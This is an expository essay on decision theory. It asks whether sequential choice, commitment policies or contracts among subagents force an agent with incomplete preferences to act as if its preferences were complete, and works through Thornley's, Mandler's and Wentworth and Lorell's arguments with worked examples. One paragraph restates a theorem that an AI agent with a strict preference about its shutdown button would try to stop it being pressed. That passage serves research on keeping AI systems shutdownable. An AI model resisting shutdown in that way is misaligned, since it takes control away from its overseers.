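# Trammelling: does sequential choice force incomplete preferences to complete?

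## What are incomplete preferences, and what would complete them?

In decision theory, an agent has complete preferences if, for any two options, it either prefers one or considers them equally good. An agent with incomplete preferences leaves at least one pair unranked. Most of the standard theory assumes completeness. Theorists have long understood what single choices look like without it, but long series of choices are harder to analyse. An agent that keeps choosing between options it cannot rank may gradually come to behave as though it had ranked them all along. This process is called trammelling.

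Suppose a buyer is choosing between a cottage in the country, option A, and a flat in the city, option B. After looking at both carefully, she prefers neither, but she doesn't consider them equally good, since she has no fixed rate at which she would trade quiet for company. Now let A-plus be the same cottage for €500 less, and A-minus the same cottage for €500 more. (In the terms of Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), A-plus is a "sweetening" of A and A-minus a "souring".) She prefers A-plus to A, and A to A-minus. But a €500 difference doesn't decide between country and city for her, so she doesn't rank B against any of the three versions of the cottage.

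Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) formally defines incomplete preferences using one relation, weak preference. An agent weakly prefers A to B when it finds A at least as good as B. If it weakly prefers A to B but not B to A, it strictly prefers A. If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent. If it weakly prefers neither to the other, the two options are incomparable. Preferences are complete when no two options are incomparable.

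### Telling a gap from a tie

The buyer looks much like someone who is indifferent, since either of them might settle the matter with a coin. The small-improvement test distinguishes them. If the buyer were indifferent between A and B, she would prefer A-plus to B, because she prefers A-plus to A and A is exactly as good to her as B. By the same reasoning, she would prefer B to A-minus. But she still has no preference when A is made €500 better or worse, so she is not indifferent. She has a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference between two options that persists when either is slightly improved or worsened. A larger change could still give her a preference. At half price, she might take the cottage at once.

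An observer can test for a preferential gap from behaviour, provided that the agent never acts against a strict preference and its preferences don't change during the test. Suppose the agent chooses A when B is also available, and later trades A for B. The first choice rules out a strict preference for B, and the trade rules out a strict preference for A. The observer then offers A-plus, which the agent prefers to A, in exchange for B, and the agent declines. An agent indifferent between A and B would have accepted, so this agent has a preferential gap between them.

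A series of this kind is needed because a single choice shows very little. In Bradley's example, a person picks a banana when there is also an apple. Her choice shows that her preferences allowed the banana, but not whether they ruled out the apple. Bradley therefore distinguishes the choices that are *permissible* given an agent's preferences, those that are *mandatory*, and the one the agent actually makes. An option is permissible if the agent's choice rule allows it, and mandatory if the rule allows nothing else.

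That distinction weakens a common defence of completeness, which *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports as "people, in the end, make choices". People do make choices, but someone who has to pick may be picking one of several permissible options with a gap between them. The same work names Savage, Aumann, Bewley and Mandler as theorists who deny that rationality requires completeness, and it gives mundane reasons why a comparison may stay unresolved, such as obscure options, too little time, or computation that is too demanding. Gustafsson defends completeness with a money-pump argument. He argues that an otherwise rational agent who violates completeness would, in some possible situation, pay for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew the decision problem in advance.

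A gap also means that no utility function can represent the agent's preferences. A utility function gives each option one number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers for ties. The agent doesn't prefer A to B or B to A, so the two would need equal numbers. But A's number is higher than that of A-minus, so B's would be too, which would mean that the agent prefers B to A-minus. It has no such preference, so no number for B works.

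Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, give much the same proof using pizza toppings. It relies on a pattern they call "strong incompleteness", in which the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, does not cover an agent with this pattern, because completeness is one of the theory's axioms. If the pattern is absent, unranked pairs do little harm because they can be treated as ties.

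### Filling the gap

A *completion* is a complete and transitive ranking that keeps all the agent's existing preferences and fills its gaps. (A ranking is transitive if, whenever the first of three options is at least as good as the second and the second at least as good as the third, the first is at least as good as the third.) For A, A-minus and B, the one thing a completion must keep is that A stands above A-minus. B can go anywhere, which makes five completions:

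- B on top, then A, then A-minus
- A and B level, with A-minus below them
- A, then B, then A-minus
- A on top, with B and A-minus level below it
- A, then A-minus, then B

Petersen (2023) gives the same five orderings in the discussion below *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Adding A-plus to the set raises the number to seven. The completions agree only on the agent's original preference, A over A-minus, and disagree about where B belongs. One can therefore picture an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of *subagents*, each with complete preferences, that acts only on judgements all the members share.

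Each way of filling the gap would change what the buyer does. If B ranked on top, she would pay a little to get the flat instead of the cottage. If B ranked at the bottom, she would pay a little to avoid the flat. If A and B ranked equally, she would buy whichever had its price cut by one euro. Gaps can also be filled one at a time. The buyer might come to prefer B to A-minus while still having no preference between A and B. Her ranking would then have fewer gaps but still be incomplete.

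Some preferences have no completion. Bradley cites the economist Kotaro Suzumura's result that a completion exists if and only if the agent's weak preferences never form a cycle containing a strict preference. The preferences over A, A-minus and B easily meet this condition. A teacher in one of Bradley's examples comes closer to failing it. She ranks Ann above Bob and Bob level with Carol, but she cannot compare Ann with Carol. Her ranking is not transitive, which Bradley considers reasonable where comparisons are missing, but it still has exactly one completion. That completion puts Ann above the other two, because a transitive ranking that keeps the teacher's first two judgements must put Ann above Carol.

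### Choosing without a full ranking

What an agent may choose depends on its choice rule as well as its preferences. Two simple rules matter most. Under *optimality*, the agent may choose an option if it finds that option at least as good as every other available option. Under *maximality*, it may choose an option if it does not strictly prefer any other available option.

If an agent's preferences are complete, the two rules allow the same choices. An optimal option is always maximal, because an agent that finds it at least as good as every other option cannot strictly prefer any of them to it. A maximal option is also optimal, because the agent strictly prefers nothing to it and, with complete preferences, must therefore find it at least as good as every other option.

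The two rules differ when preferences have a gap. Suppose the buyer is offered A and B and finds neither at least as good as the other. Optimality then allows her neither option, while maximality allows her both. Bradley concludes that optimality is too strict, because an agent that cannot compare two options should normally be free to take either. He notes that, with a finite set of options, maximality always allows at least one choice if the agent's strict preferences contain no cycles. Optimality guarantees this only if the preferences are also complete. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (2015) describes a similar view held by the economist Amartya Sen, that people often have to decide before they have ranked everything, and that maximising only requires not choosing an option they know to be worse than another.

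Maximality has one odd consequence. The buyer may choose A or B from a menu of A, A-minus and B, but not A-minus, because she prefers A to it. If A is removed, A-minus becomes permissible, since she prefers nothing that remains. No complete ranking yields this pattern. A complete ranking can fit the first menu only by placing A and B level at the top with A-minus below, but that ranking allows only B from the second menu. Petersen uses a similar example, with a sweetened version of B, to argue that a model with complete preferences will mispredict an agent with gaps in its preferences.

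### Choosing in sequence

The buyer's trouble with A-minus matters in practice when she has to choose more than once, because her first choice can make A unavailable. Decision theorists draw such problems as *decision trees*. At a choice node the agent picks a branch, at a chance node chance determines the branch, and every path ends in an outcome. A *plan* specifies what the agent will do at every choice node it may reach. If a plan leads through chance nodes, its result is a *lottery*, a probability distribution over outcomes, which Gustafsson calls a "prospect". A plan is *dominated* if the agent strictly prefers the result of another available plan. In the single-souring money pump, for instance, an agent that holds A can swap it for B and then swap B for A-minus. The plan of making both swaps is dominated, because the agent would have kept A by making neither.

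An agent can go about a tree in four ways.

- *Myopic* choice takes each decision in isolation, as if it were the only one the agent would ever make. A myopic agent may make both swaps, since at neither step does it give up something for a thing it likes less.
- In *naive* choice the agent compares the results of all the plans still open to it and sets out on one whose result it finds acceptable. It does not ask whether it will later depart from the plan, and at the next node it compares afresh.
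- *Sophisticated* choice works by backward induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the last nodes, then what it would do one step earlier given those predictions, and so on back to the present. It treats its own later conduct as a fact to plan around.
- A *resolute* agent settles on a plan at the outset and carries it out. It does so even at a node where it would have chosen differently had it arrived there with no plan.

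Backward induction has to be modified when preferences have gaps. Maximality permits both B and A-minus at the second swap, so the agent has no single prediction to use when deciding on the first. Petersen adopts a remedy from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which the agent splits the problem into one part for each choice it might make at the second swap, solves each part separately and then picks the solution it likes best.

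### The worry, and three routes to it

An agent can avoid dominated plans by letting the options it has passed up affect its later choices. Having once had the chance to keep A, it declines to swap B for A-minus, just as if it preferred B to A-minus. If enough choices have this effect, the agent might end up behaving like one that has complete preferences and chooses by optimality, whatever gaps its preferences had at the beginning. Petersen coined the word "trammelling" for this in 2023, while discussing it as a possible objection to his own choice rule, and the definition has been disputed since. Trammelling could happen in three ways. The agent's past choices might constrain it, as in the declined swap. Its parts might make contracts with one another, as the subagents do in Wentworth and Lorell's argument. Or it might face bets, which require a rule for comparing lotteries. Candidates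 for that rule include two principles that Francis and Gustafsson set against each other in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. One concerns the overall chances of good outcomes, and the other concerns what a gamble is guaranteed not to bring.

The answer matters to people who want artificial agents to accept shutdown because of a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad (2026) restates in a sceptical review, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Under the theorem's six assumptions, an agent that strictly prefers what it expects with its shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to get it pressed. A preferential gap between running for a shorter and for a longer time would remove both motives for as long as the gap lasts.

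## How can past choices fill a preference gap?

An agent's history can start to act as a preference in a sequence of just two choices. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) presents the single-souring money pump as a small tree, which he credits to the philosopher Ruth Chang. At the first node, the agent either takes A and stops, or moves on to a second node, where it chooses between A-minus and B. The buyer, for example, can sign for the cottage today, or come back tomorrow and choose between the flat and the same cottage, which will then cost €500 more.

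As in the version with two swaps, a buyer who chooses myopically may wait and then take the more expensive cottage. She has then paid €500 for nothing, although she knew both days' offers from the start. Thornley calls the pump "non-forcing" because she could have signed today, or taken the flat tomorrow, without acting against any preference. A seller who set it up to gain the €500 might end up selling her the flat instead.

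The economist Michael Mandler uses this weakness to tell a gap from a tie. In *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, Mandler (2009) finds that the two can't be told apart by behaviour in a single choice, but can be in a sequence of trades. An agent that only swaps options it is indifferent between never ends up with something worse than it started with, while an agent that swaps unranked options can. In *The Myth of the Indifference Curve*, Mandler (2025) turns this into a test. Two options are tied if swapping one for the other can never turn a harmless sequence of trades into one that leads from a better option to a worse one.

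The buyer's preference between A and B fails the test for a tie. Swapping B for A-minus is harmless on its own, because she doesn't think B is better. But if she first swaps A for B, the two trades together take her from A to A-minus. She therefore has a gap between A and B. Mandler shows that two options pass this test exactly when every option better than one is also better than the other, and every option worse than one is also worse than the other. A and B fail this version too, because A-minus is worse than A but not worse than B.

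### Refusing anything worse than a refused option

Thornley proposes that once an agent has turned down an option, it should never choose anything it ranks strictly below that option. If the buyer follows this policy and waits, she turns down A. The dearer cottage, A-minus, is worse than A, so tomorrow she takes the flat. She may still sign today, because the policy only rules out waiting and then buying A-minus. Thornley argues that the policy protects an agent with preference gaps from every money pump directed at such agents. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), applies a similar idea to whole plans.

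The policy would be less attractive if it sometimes made the agent choose against a strict preference. Thornley proves that it never does if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows in advance which trades it will meet, and can reason by backward induction. Suppose the agent passes up A and then faces a choice between B and C. It foresaw this choice and would have kept A if both options were worse, so at least one of them is not worse than A. To make the agent act against a preference, the policy would have to rule out B for being worse than A and leave only C, which the agent likes less than B. But by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Both options would then be worse than A, which we have ruled out.

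The proof depends on the assumption about foresight. If the buyer passed up A expecting the flat, and the next day found only the more expensive cottage and an even more expensive one, the policy would rule out both. Thornley thinks a bad result in such a case need not mean that the agent's preferences are defective, because ignorance can explain it.

In the comments on Thornley's post, Gustafsson objected that the policy is a form of resolute choice that he had already criticised in his book. When the agent chooses between A-minus and B, A is no longer available, and A-minus is no worse than B. Gustafsson argued that the agent therefore has no reason to rule out A-minus. He also observed that immunity to money pumps is not enough reason to adopt the policy, since an agent with complete preferences has the same immunity.

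Thornley was willing to grant that the agent has no reason to refuse A-minus. He was making a claim about what advanced artificial agents will do, and he thought they might well follow a policy that protects them and never requires them to act against a preference. Trammelling also concerns how an agent comes to behave, so Gustafsson's point about what rationality requires does not settle whether it happens. Gustafsson's point about immunity is harder to dismiss, because an agent that follows the policy and an agent that has filled its gaps can both avoid A-minus by taking B, and it isn't obvious how much they still differ.

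A commenter using the name Shiney asked Thornley whether an agent that has passed up A now effectively prefers B to A-minus, since it reliably takes B over A-minus despite having had no preference between them. Thornley replied that the answer was roughly yes, but that the agent's preferences as a whole would become complete in this sense only after it had turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take very long or never happen. His exact condition was that the agent's preferences are "functionally complete" once, for every pair of options with a gap between them, it has turned down something it strictly prefers to one of the pair.

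### Two histories, one set of preferences

A slightly larger example shows what this condition involves. Suppose Rosa and Tom are comparing three cottages and two flats. Both rank cottage A3 above A2 and A2 above A1, and both rank flat B2 above B1. Neither can rank any cottage against any flat, so each has six gaps.

Rosa holds A2 and swaps it for B1. She has turned down A2, so she must refuse A1 and always takes B1 when choosing between A1 and B1. Tom holds B2 and swaps it for A1. He must then refuse B1, so he always takes A1 from the same pair. Someone who met them only after these swaps would infer that Rosa prefers B1 to A1 and that Tom prefers A1 to B1.

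Rosa and Tom did not start with these rankings, and neither has learned anything about cottages or flats since. Their choices differ because their past offers differed. Their choices could also have differed after identical offers. If both had to choose between A2 and B2, and a coin flip gave Rosa the flat and Tom the cottage, Rosa would again have to refuse A1 and Tom would have to refuse B1. Declining a swap has the same effect as making one, since either way the agent passes up an option.

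Rosa's swap closes only two of her six gaps, those between A1 and the two flats. The other four involve A2 and A3, and neither is worse than anything she has given up. She can even take A2 back, because the policy forbids only options strictly worse than a refused one. Tom's swap closes three gaps, since B1 was unranked against all three cottages.

More gaps close as the record of refused options grows. If Rosa goes on trading, her record might develop like this:

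| Rosa's swap | Options she must now refuse | Gaps still open |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | All six |
| A2 for B1 | A1 | A2–B1, A2–B2, A3–B1, A3–B2 |
| B1 for A3 | A1 | A2–B1, A2–B2, A3–B1, A3–B2 |
| A3 for B2 | A1, A2 | A3–B1, A3–B2 |
| B2 for A3 | A1, A2, B1 | A3–B2 |

Giving up B1 changes nothing, because no option is worse than B1. The gap between A3 and B2 can never close, because no option is better than either of them, so Rosa can't turn down anything that would rule one out. By Thornley's condition, her preferences over these five options will not become functionally complete however long she trades. But if a seller could always find a slightly better cottage, there would be no best one, and each gap left open after one refusal could close with a later one.

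Some gaps close without producing a ranking. After the first swap, Rosa takes B1 over A1. By the last row she must refuse both, so she no longer acts as if she preferred either to the other. Under Thornley's condition, the pair still counts as settled because Rosa has turned down something better than at least one of the two.

Testing for a preference gap can help to close it. An agent that passes the small-improvement test by keeping B has turned down A-plus, so under Thornley's policy it must refuse A from then on. The test shows that the agent had a gap between A and B, but afterwards the agent behaves as if it preferred B to A. Its gap between A-plus and B is still open.

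### Keeping what one has

Economists have mostly studied a different rule for agents with gaps, which is to keep the status quo. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that agents can protect themselves from harm by leaving the status quo only for an unambiguously better option. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a version that goes back to Bewley, in which an agent leaves its default option if and only if it prefers the alternative. The philosopher Toby Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, also considers it reasonable to keep the status quo when options are incommensurate in value.

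In the Princeton working paper *Sequential Choice with Incomplete Preferences*, Mu (2021) studies an agent that applies such a rule to a list. The agent compares its current choice with the next item, switches if it prefers the new one, and keeps what it has if the two are incomparable. Mu works out which patterns of choice this procedure can produce and which preferences could explain a given pattern.

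The order of the list can change which home the buyer ends up with. If she sees the cottage A, then the flat B, then the cheaper cottage A-plus, she stays with A when she sees B and then switches to A-plus. If she sees B first, she keeps it to the end. But if her strict preferences are transitive, she never finishes with something worse than another item on the list. To do so, she would have had to pass up one item and later switch to another that was worse than it but better than what she held. By transitivity, the item she passed up would also have been better than what she held, so she would have taken it.

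In the two-swap version of the single-souring pump, this rule prevents the first swap. The buyer holds A, cannot rank B against it, and keeps A, without needing to remember past refusals. The rule also gives none of her preference gaps a lasting direction, since she refuses B when she holds A-minus and refuses A-minus when she holds B. Her choices can even form a cycle, because she keeps A-minus rather than take B, keeps B rather than take A, and gives up A-minus for A. Mandler accepts that such choices can be intransitive, and argues that they do the agent no harm. The same rule produces the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up a thing than they would pay to get it. If the buyer owned the cottage, she might refuse to exchange it for the flat and €500, and if she owned the flat, she might refuse to exchange it for the cottage and €500.

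An agent that stays put misses improvements it can reach only through an option it can't rank against what it has. If the buyer must swap A for B before she can swap B for A-plus, she refuses the first trade and keeps A when she could have had A-plus. Thornley notes this failure in a similar rule that Wentworth had proposed, and the subagents in Wentworth and Lorell's argument make contracts to avoid the same loss. Thornley's own policy allows the buyer to make both swaps. Whether it also requires her to give up A depends on whether declining the swap for B counts as turning down the A-plus it would have led to.

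Under the status quo rule, Rosa would not have started the trades in the table. She would have kept A2 until someone offered her A3, and all six gaps would have remained. Thornley's policy lets her move between cottages and flats, but she loses some of her freedom to choose between them as she trades.

### Does the agent now have a preference?

When Rosa always takes B1 over A1, she may have acquired a preference, or she may only be acting as if she had one. Thornley later called such behaviour "functional completing" to leave the question open. Preferences usually affect more than direct choices. Someone who prefers B to A-minus will normally give up at least a little to make B more likely and A-minus less likely. An agent might reliably choose B over A-minus without doing this.

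The results of Thornley's policy depend on how the chance to pay arises. Suppose the buyer has passed up A and now holds A-minus by accident. Someone offers to swap it for the flat at €500 above the flat's usual price. If keeping something counts as choosing it, the policy forbids her to keep A-minus. The overpriced flat is not worse than A, since a €500 change does not close the preference gap between cottage and flat, so she must accept. She pays €500 to move from A-minus to B, which her preferences alone gave her no reason to do.

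Suppose instead that a coin toss will give her either B or A-minus, and that she can pay €10 to improve her chance of B. The policy no longer requires her to pay. It forbids only what she strictly disprefers to A, and she may well be unable to rank the gamble against A, since it could give her B. Her preferences also give her no reason to pay, because the €10 would only shift some probability from A-minus to B, and she has no preference between them. The money would also be wasted if the coin was going to give her B anyway. An agent that preferred B to A-minus by a wide enough margin would pay in both cases.

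The disposition also depends on Rosa's memory of her past choices. If she forgot that she had held A2, nothing would stop her from taking A1. If she had instead come to prefer flats, she could forget the trade and still choose B1.

Mandler (2004) gives a further reason not to credit her with a new preference. Behavioural economists usually let a person's preferences change with what the person owns. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler objects that this treats one person as several distinct agents, so that many claims about preferences cannot be tested empirically and nobody can judge whether a decision made the person better or worse off. He explains the same behaviour with incomplete preferences that do not change. Gerasimou (2015) likewise derives both status quo bias and the tendency to defer choices from a single preference relation that does not depend on a reference point.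 When that relation is complete, his model reduces to ordinary rational choice.

Similarly, Rosa's original preferences and a list of what she has turned down explain why she takes B1 over A1 after her first swap, why she later refuses both, and why she would still take A2 back early on. If we instead said that she gains a new preference after each trade, we would need several successive sets of preferences to explain the same choices. We would also be suggesting, perhaps wrongly, that she would pay for better odds of getting B1. But a seller who only wants to know whether she will take A1 when B1 is the alternative can use either description, since both predict the same choice.

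## How would contracts among subagents complete a group's preferences?

A committee that needs everyone's consent will keep what it has until it finds a change that nobody opposes. Like an agent that follows the status quo rule, it can therefore miss an improvement if the only way to get there is through an option that one member dislikes. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members can avoid this loss by giving up some of their vetoes in advance, and that doing so completes the committee's preferences.

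### From committees to contracts

Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he argued that financial markets need not maximise a utility function, even though they are hard to exploit. One of his examples is a committee of two ordering a pizza. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither minds the other's topping. They will exchange a plain pizza for one with either topping, and either of those for a pizza with both. But they never exchange a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse, because one of them always objects.

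Nobody can pump money out of this committee, because a trade goes through only if it leaves no member worse off. No series of trades can therefore leave the committee with something both members like less than what it had at the start. Yet the committee does not treat the two toppings as a tie, since a little extra cheese would not make it switch from one to the other. Wentworth argued that any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options can be modelled as such a committee with enough members.

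Markets work similarly, because each trader can refuse any trade that involves their own goods. The market's response to an offer can depend on who owns what, even if prices stay the same. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. The market sells a large batch of mushrooms for peppers when nearly everything belongs to Alice, who cares more about peppers, but not when nearly everything belongs to Bob, who cares more about mushrooms.

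In the dialogue, Wentworth says that such a market avoids money pumps but passes up certain gains. Suppose an outsider offers two trades. In one, Alice gives up a pepper and Bob gains two mushrooms. In the other, Alice gains three peppers and Bob gives up two mushrooms. Alice vetoes the first trade and Bob vetoes the second. Soares objects that capable traders would not pass up the gain. If they accepted both trades, Alice would gain two peppers overall and Bob would end up where he started. Alice could then give Bob one pepper, leaving each of them with one more than before.

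Subagents could gain from a contract even if side payments were impossible. Suppose Alice and Bob know that they will receive one of two equally likely offers. Either Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses one dollar, or the reverse. Whoever would lose the dollar has a reason to refuse once they see the offer, but beforehand both have a reason to promise to accept either one, since each expects to gain almost half a million dollars.

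Soares did not think the traders' utility functions alone could determine the terms of such deals. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so adding Alice's utility to Bob's gives no meaningful total, and the traders also need some idea of what each considers fair. He also granted that many existing systems are even worse at taking certain gains than at avoiding money pumps, but his claim was about traders who want the gain and are clever enough to see it.

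The objection persuaded Wentworth, but he didn't develop it for over a year. He returned to it when Thornley entered a contest with a proposal for using incomplete preferences to keep artificial agents willing to be shut down. That proposal could fail if agents tend to complete their preferences.

### Two people and a pizza

In Wentworth and Lorell's model, John and David share one pizza and like its possible toppings to different degrees:

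| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John prefers both of these to anchovy, while David prefers anchovy to both. As a pair, they therefore prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. They receive a few offers, say three, each to replace their current pizza with another chosen at random. They accept an offer if both prefer the new pizza, and otherwise one of them vetoes it.

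These vetoes can leave John and David with mushroom when they might have had pepperoni, which they both prefer. John refuses to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to trade anchovy for pepperoni, so they never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

John and David could sign a contract before any offers arrive. John promises not to veto a move from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to veto a move from anchovy to pepperoni. Their other vetoes stay in place. The pair now acts on a complete ranking, with sausage at the top, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

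Neither man's tastes have changed, and each loses utility when he keeps his promise. When the pair moves from mushroom to anchovy, John loses one unit of utility and David gains two. When it moves from anchovy to pepperoni, David loses one and John gains two. If both moves are equally likely, each man gains more from the other's promise than he loses by keeping his own. But if one move is more than twice as likely as the other, the man who allows the more common move loses overall.

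A one-round version with invented numbers shows both cases. Suppose the pair starts with either mushroom or anchovy and then receives a single offer, which is equally likely to be mushroom, anchovy or pepperoni. The table gives each man's expected utility and the chance that the pair ends up with each topping.

| Starting pizza | Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David | John |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
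| Mushroom 1/2, anchovy 1/2 | None | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.17 | 1.67 |
| Mushroom 1/2, anchovy 1/2 | Both drop their vetoes | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2.33 | 1.83 |
| Mushroom 1/4, anchovy 3/4 | None | 1/6 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 2.58 | 1.33 |
| Mushroom 1/4, anchovy 3/4 | Both drop their vetoes | 1/12 | 7/12 | 1/3 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| Mushroom 1/4, anchovy 3/4 | John drops his, David drops his with chance 1/3 | 1/12 | 3/4 | 1/6 | 2.67 | 1.42 |

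When the two starting pizzas are equally likely, the simple contract works well. It adds a 1/6 chance that mushroom becomes anchovy and the same chance that anchovy becomes pepperoni. The probability of anchovy stays at one half, while a probability of 1/6 moves from mushroom to pepperoni. Each man values pepperoni one unit more than mushroom, so each gains 1/6 of a unit on average.

When the pair usually starts with anchovy, David has to keep his promise three times as often as John. David's expected utility falls from 2.58 to 2.50, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. When the two men sign, a random draw decides whether David's promise applies. If it applies with probability 1/3, the two moves are again equally likely. Anchovy's probability stays at 3/4, a probability of 1/12 moves from mushroom to pepperoni, and each man's expected utility rises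 by 1/12.

Other contracts would also help both men. If John always drops his veto, both benefit as long as David's chance of dropping his is between 1/6 and 2/3. John would prefer a chance near 2/3, and David one near 1/6. But for most of that range, whether both benefit depends on exactly how much each man likes each topping. If David liked anchovy far more than the table shows, he would reject any contract that made anchovy less likely. The contract with a chance of one third doesn't depend on such details, because it keeps the chance of anchovy the same and replaces some mushroom with pepperoni, which is an improvement for anyone who prefers pepperoni to mushroom.

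### The general argument

*Why Not Subagents?* extends this reasoning to any finite set of states that a group might trade between. The argument starts from strong incompleteness, where the group prefers a state Y to a state X but can't rank a third state Z against either. In the example, X is mushroom, Y is pepperoni and Z is anchovy.

Wentworth and Lorell claim that a group with strongly incomplete preferences can always find a random contract that moves some probability from X to Y without changing the chance of Z. The contract specifies the chance *p* that the group will accept Z in place of X and the chance *q* that it will accept Y in place of Z. The group's chance of ending up with Z rises with *p* and falls with *q*.

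To find the right values of *p* and *q*, the group first sets both to one and checks whether Z is more or less likely than it was without a contract. If Z is less likely, as anchovy was when the pair usually started with it, the group keeps *p* at one and lowers *q*. When *q* reaches zero, the group sometimes moves from X to Z but never from Z to Y, so Z is more likely than it was without a contract. The chance of Z changes continuously with *q*, so by the intermediate value theorem, some value of *q* between zero and one leaves that chance unchanged. If Z is instead more likely when both are one, the group keeps *q* at one and lowers *p*. A pair that starts with mushroom three quarters of the time would do this, with David always dropping his veto and John dropping his with a chance of one third.

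A random contract may fill only one of the two gaps, but it always fills at least one, because the method always sets either *p* or *q* to one. When the draw lets David keep his veto, the pair accepts both anchovy and pepperoni in place of mushroom but still can't rank them against each other. Its preferences are no longer strongly incomplete, though, because no topping is now unranked against two others that are ranked against each other.

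In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, a reader pointed out that such contracts can still waste opportunities. Suppose that offers to swap anchovy for pepperoni are three times as common as offers to swap mushroom for anchovy. Under the method, David then drops his veto with a probability of only one third, so the pair will usually stop at anchovy even if both offers arrive in a useful order. Wentworth replied that he and Lorell had not claimed to find the best contract. Their argument only needs a contract that is better than none, which is enough to show that a group with strongly incomplete preferences could do better.

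Wentworth and Lorell show that a utility function can represent a group's preferences if those preferences are not strongly incomplete. They first put each state in its own set. They then merge two sets whenever the group has no preference between any state in one and any state in the other, and repeat this until no more sets can be merged. The group then has no preferences between states in the same set, but any two sets have at least one preference between their states.

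Suppose the group prefers state A to state B, which is in a different set, and let A′ be another state in A's set. The group must rank A′ against B, because otherwise A′ would be unranked against both A and B even though the group prefers A to B, which is strong incompleteness. The group must also prefer A′ to B. If it preferred B to A′, transitivity would make it prefer A to A′, but it has no preferences between states in the same set. Repeating this argument shows that the group prefers every state in A's set to every state in B's. The sets can therefore be put in a single order from worst to best, and each state's utility can be its set's position in that order.

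If John and David's menu had no mushroom, the pair would rank cheese at the bottom, pepperoni and anchovy together in the middle, and sausage at the top. They would still refuse to swap pepperoni for anchovy or the reverse. Wentworth and Lorell count this as a tie, and suggest treating the group as needing some small incentive to trade. That works only while the menu is coarse. If the menu also had a pizza with slightly more anchovy, which both men prefer to the ordinary anchovy pizza but John still likes less than pepperoni, the preferences would be strongly incomplete again. With finely graded options, nearly every gap in a group's preferences would give its members a reason to write a contract.

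Wentworth and Lorell connect the two parts with an argument about stability. A group with strongly incomplete preferences has a reason to change them, because some contract would improve its results by its original standards, while a group without strong incompleteness already acts on a utility function. So if a group keeps adopting contracts until none would help, it will end up with a utility function.

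This step is the least detailed. A group's preferences may have many gaps, and filling one can affect how useful it is to fill another. Wentworth and Lorell do not work out which completion the group would choose. They argue that if the group can write any contract and the set of possible contracts is compact, the members only have to bargain over which of the good contracts to sign. Compactness here ensures that the group can't go on improving its contract forever without reaching a best one. In a comment on the post, one of the pair accepted this reasoning but wished it were more constructive.

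The utility function they construct ranks states, but it doesn't settle how the group should choose between gambles, as expected utility theory requires. For that, the theory needs further axioms, including independence, under which mixing the same third gamble into two others never reverses a preference between them. When a commenter asked how the argument bears on such axioms, Wentworth answered that he hadn't looked into violations of independence much and didn't know. The commenter then suggested, as a hunch, that contracts might preserve completeness by giving up independence.

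### When the contract fails

Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as an intuitive sketch and list several problems with it. One is that the pair may want a pizza for what they can later trade it for. This doesn't happen in their model because every offer applies to whatever the pair holds. But if offers were for particular swaps, and many vegetarians wanted to trade sausage pizza for mushroom, John and David would want mushroom even though neither much likes it.

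That could make their contract harmful. Suppose they have time for one more trade, there is a 60% chance that a vegetarian will offer sausage for mushroom, and nobody is making offers for pepperoni. Holding mushroom is worth 2.8 to David and 3.2 to John, compared with 2 and 3 for pepperoni. A contract that moved probability from mushroom to pepperoni would now make both of them worse off.

Wentworth and Lorell propose replacing the utility of each topping with the value of holding it, including what it may lead to. They think most of the argument should then carry over, but these values change over time. Mushroom falls back to its original value if no vegetarian appears before the last chance to trade. It would also lose value if the pair learned that there were fewer vegetarians than they had thought. A contract that fixed one ranking at the start could therefore become a bad one. Wentworth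 and Lorell suggest that the members may instead need to agree on a policy for how to respond as time passes and they learn more. Such a policy might rank mushroom above pepperoni one day and below it the next.

The members may also disagree about which offers are likely. In the one-round example, suppose David puts the chance of starting with mushroom at 1/4 and John puts it at 2/3. John expects to have to keep his promise often, so he will sign only if David's veto is more likely to be dropped than his own. David will sign only if his veto is less than two thirds as likely to be dropped as John's. No choice of probabilities satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between members who disagree about the odds might restore the gain.

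The argument also fails if one of the trades can never happen. Suppose nobody ever offers the pair anchovy. John's promise is worthless to David, because John will never have a chance to keep it. If David gave up his veto, he would lose anchovy and get nothing back, so there is no contract that both would want. The pair could still remove the strong incompleteness by ranking anchovy above mushroom, but this wouldn't change what they ended up with. Wentworth accepts that in such cases the argument gives only a weaker result, that the group is indifferent between completing its preferences and leaving them alone.

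Irreversible choices can have the same effect. One commenter imagined John and David choosing who should live. In principle, the two might do better on average by agreeing to move first to a state where John is dead and David is alive, and then to one where John is alive and free. But nobody can bring John back to life, so he has no reason to agree to the first move. Another commenter replied that John and David could instead trade promises about who will die tomorrow, while both are still alive to bargain. That might help in some cases, but only if they see the choice coming.

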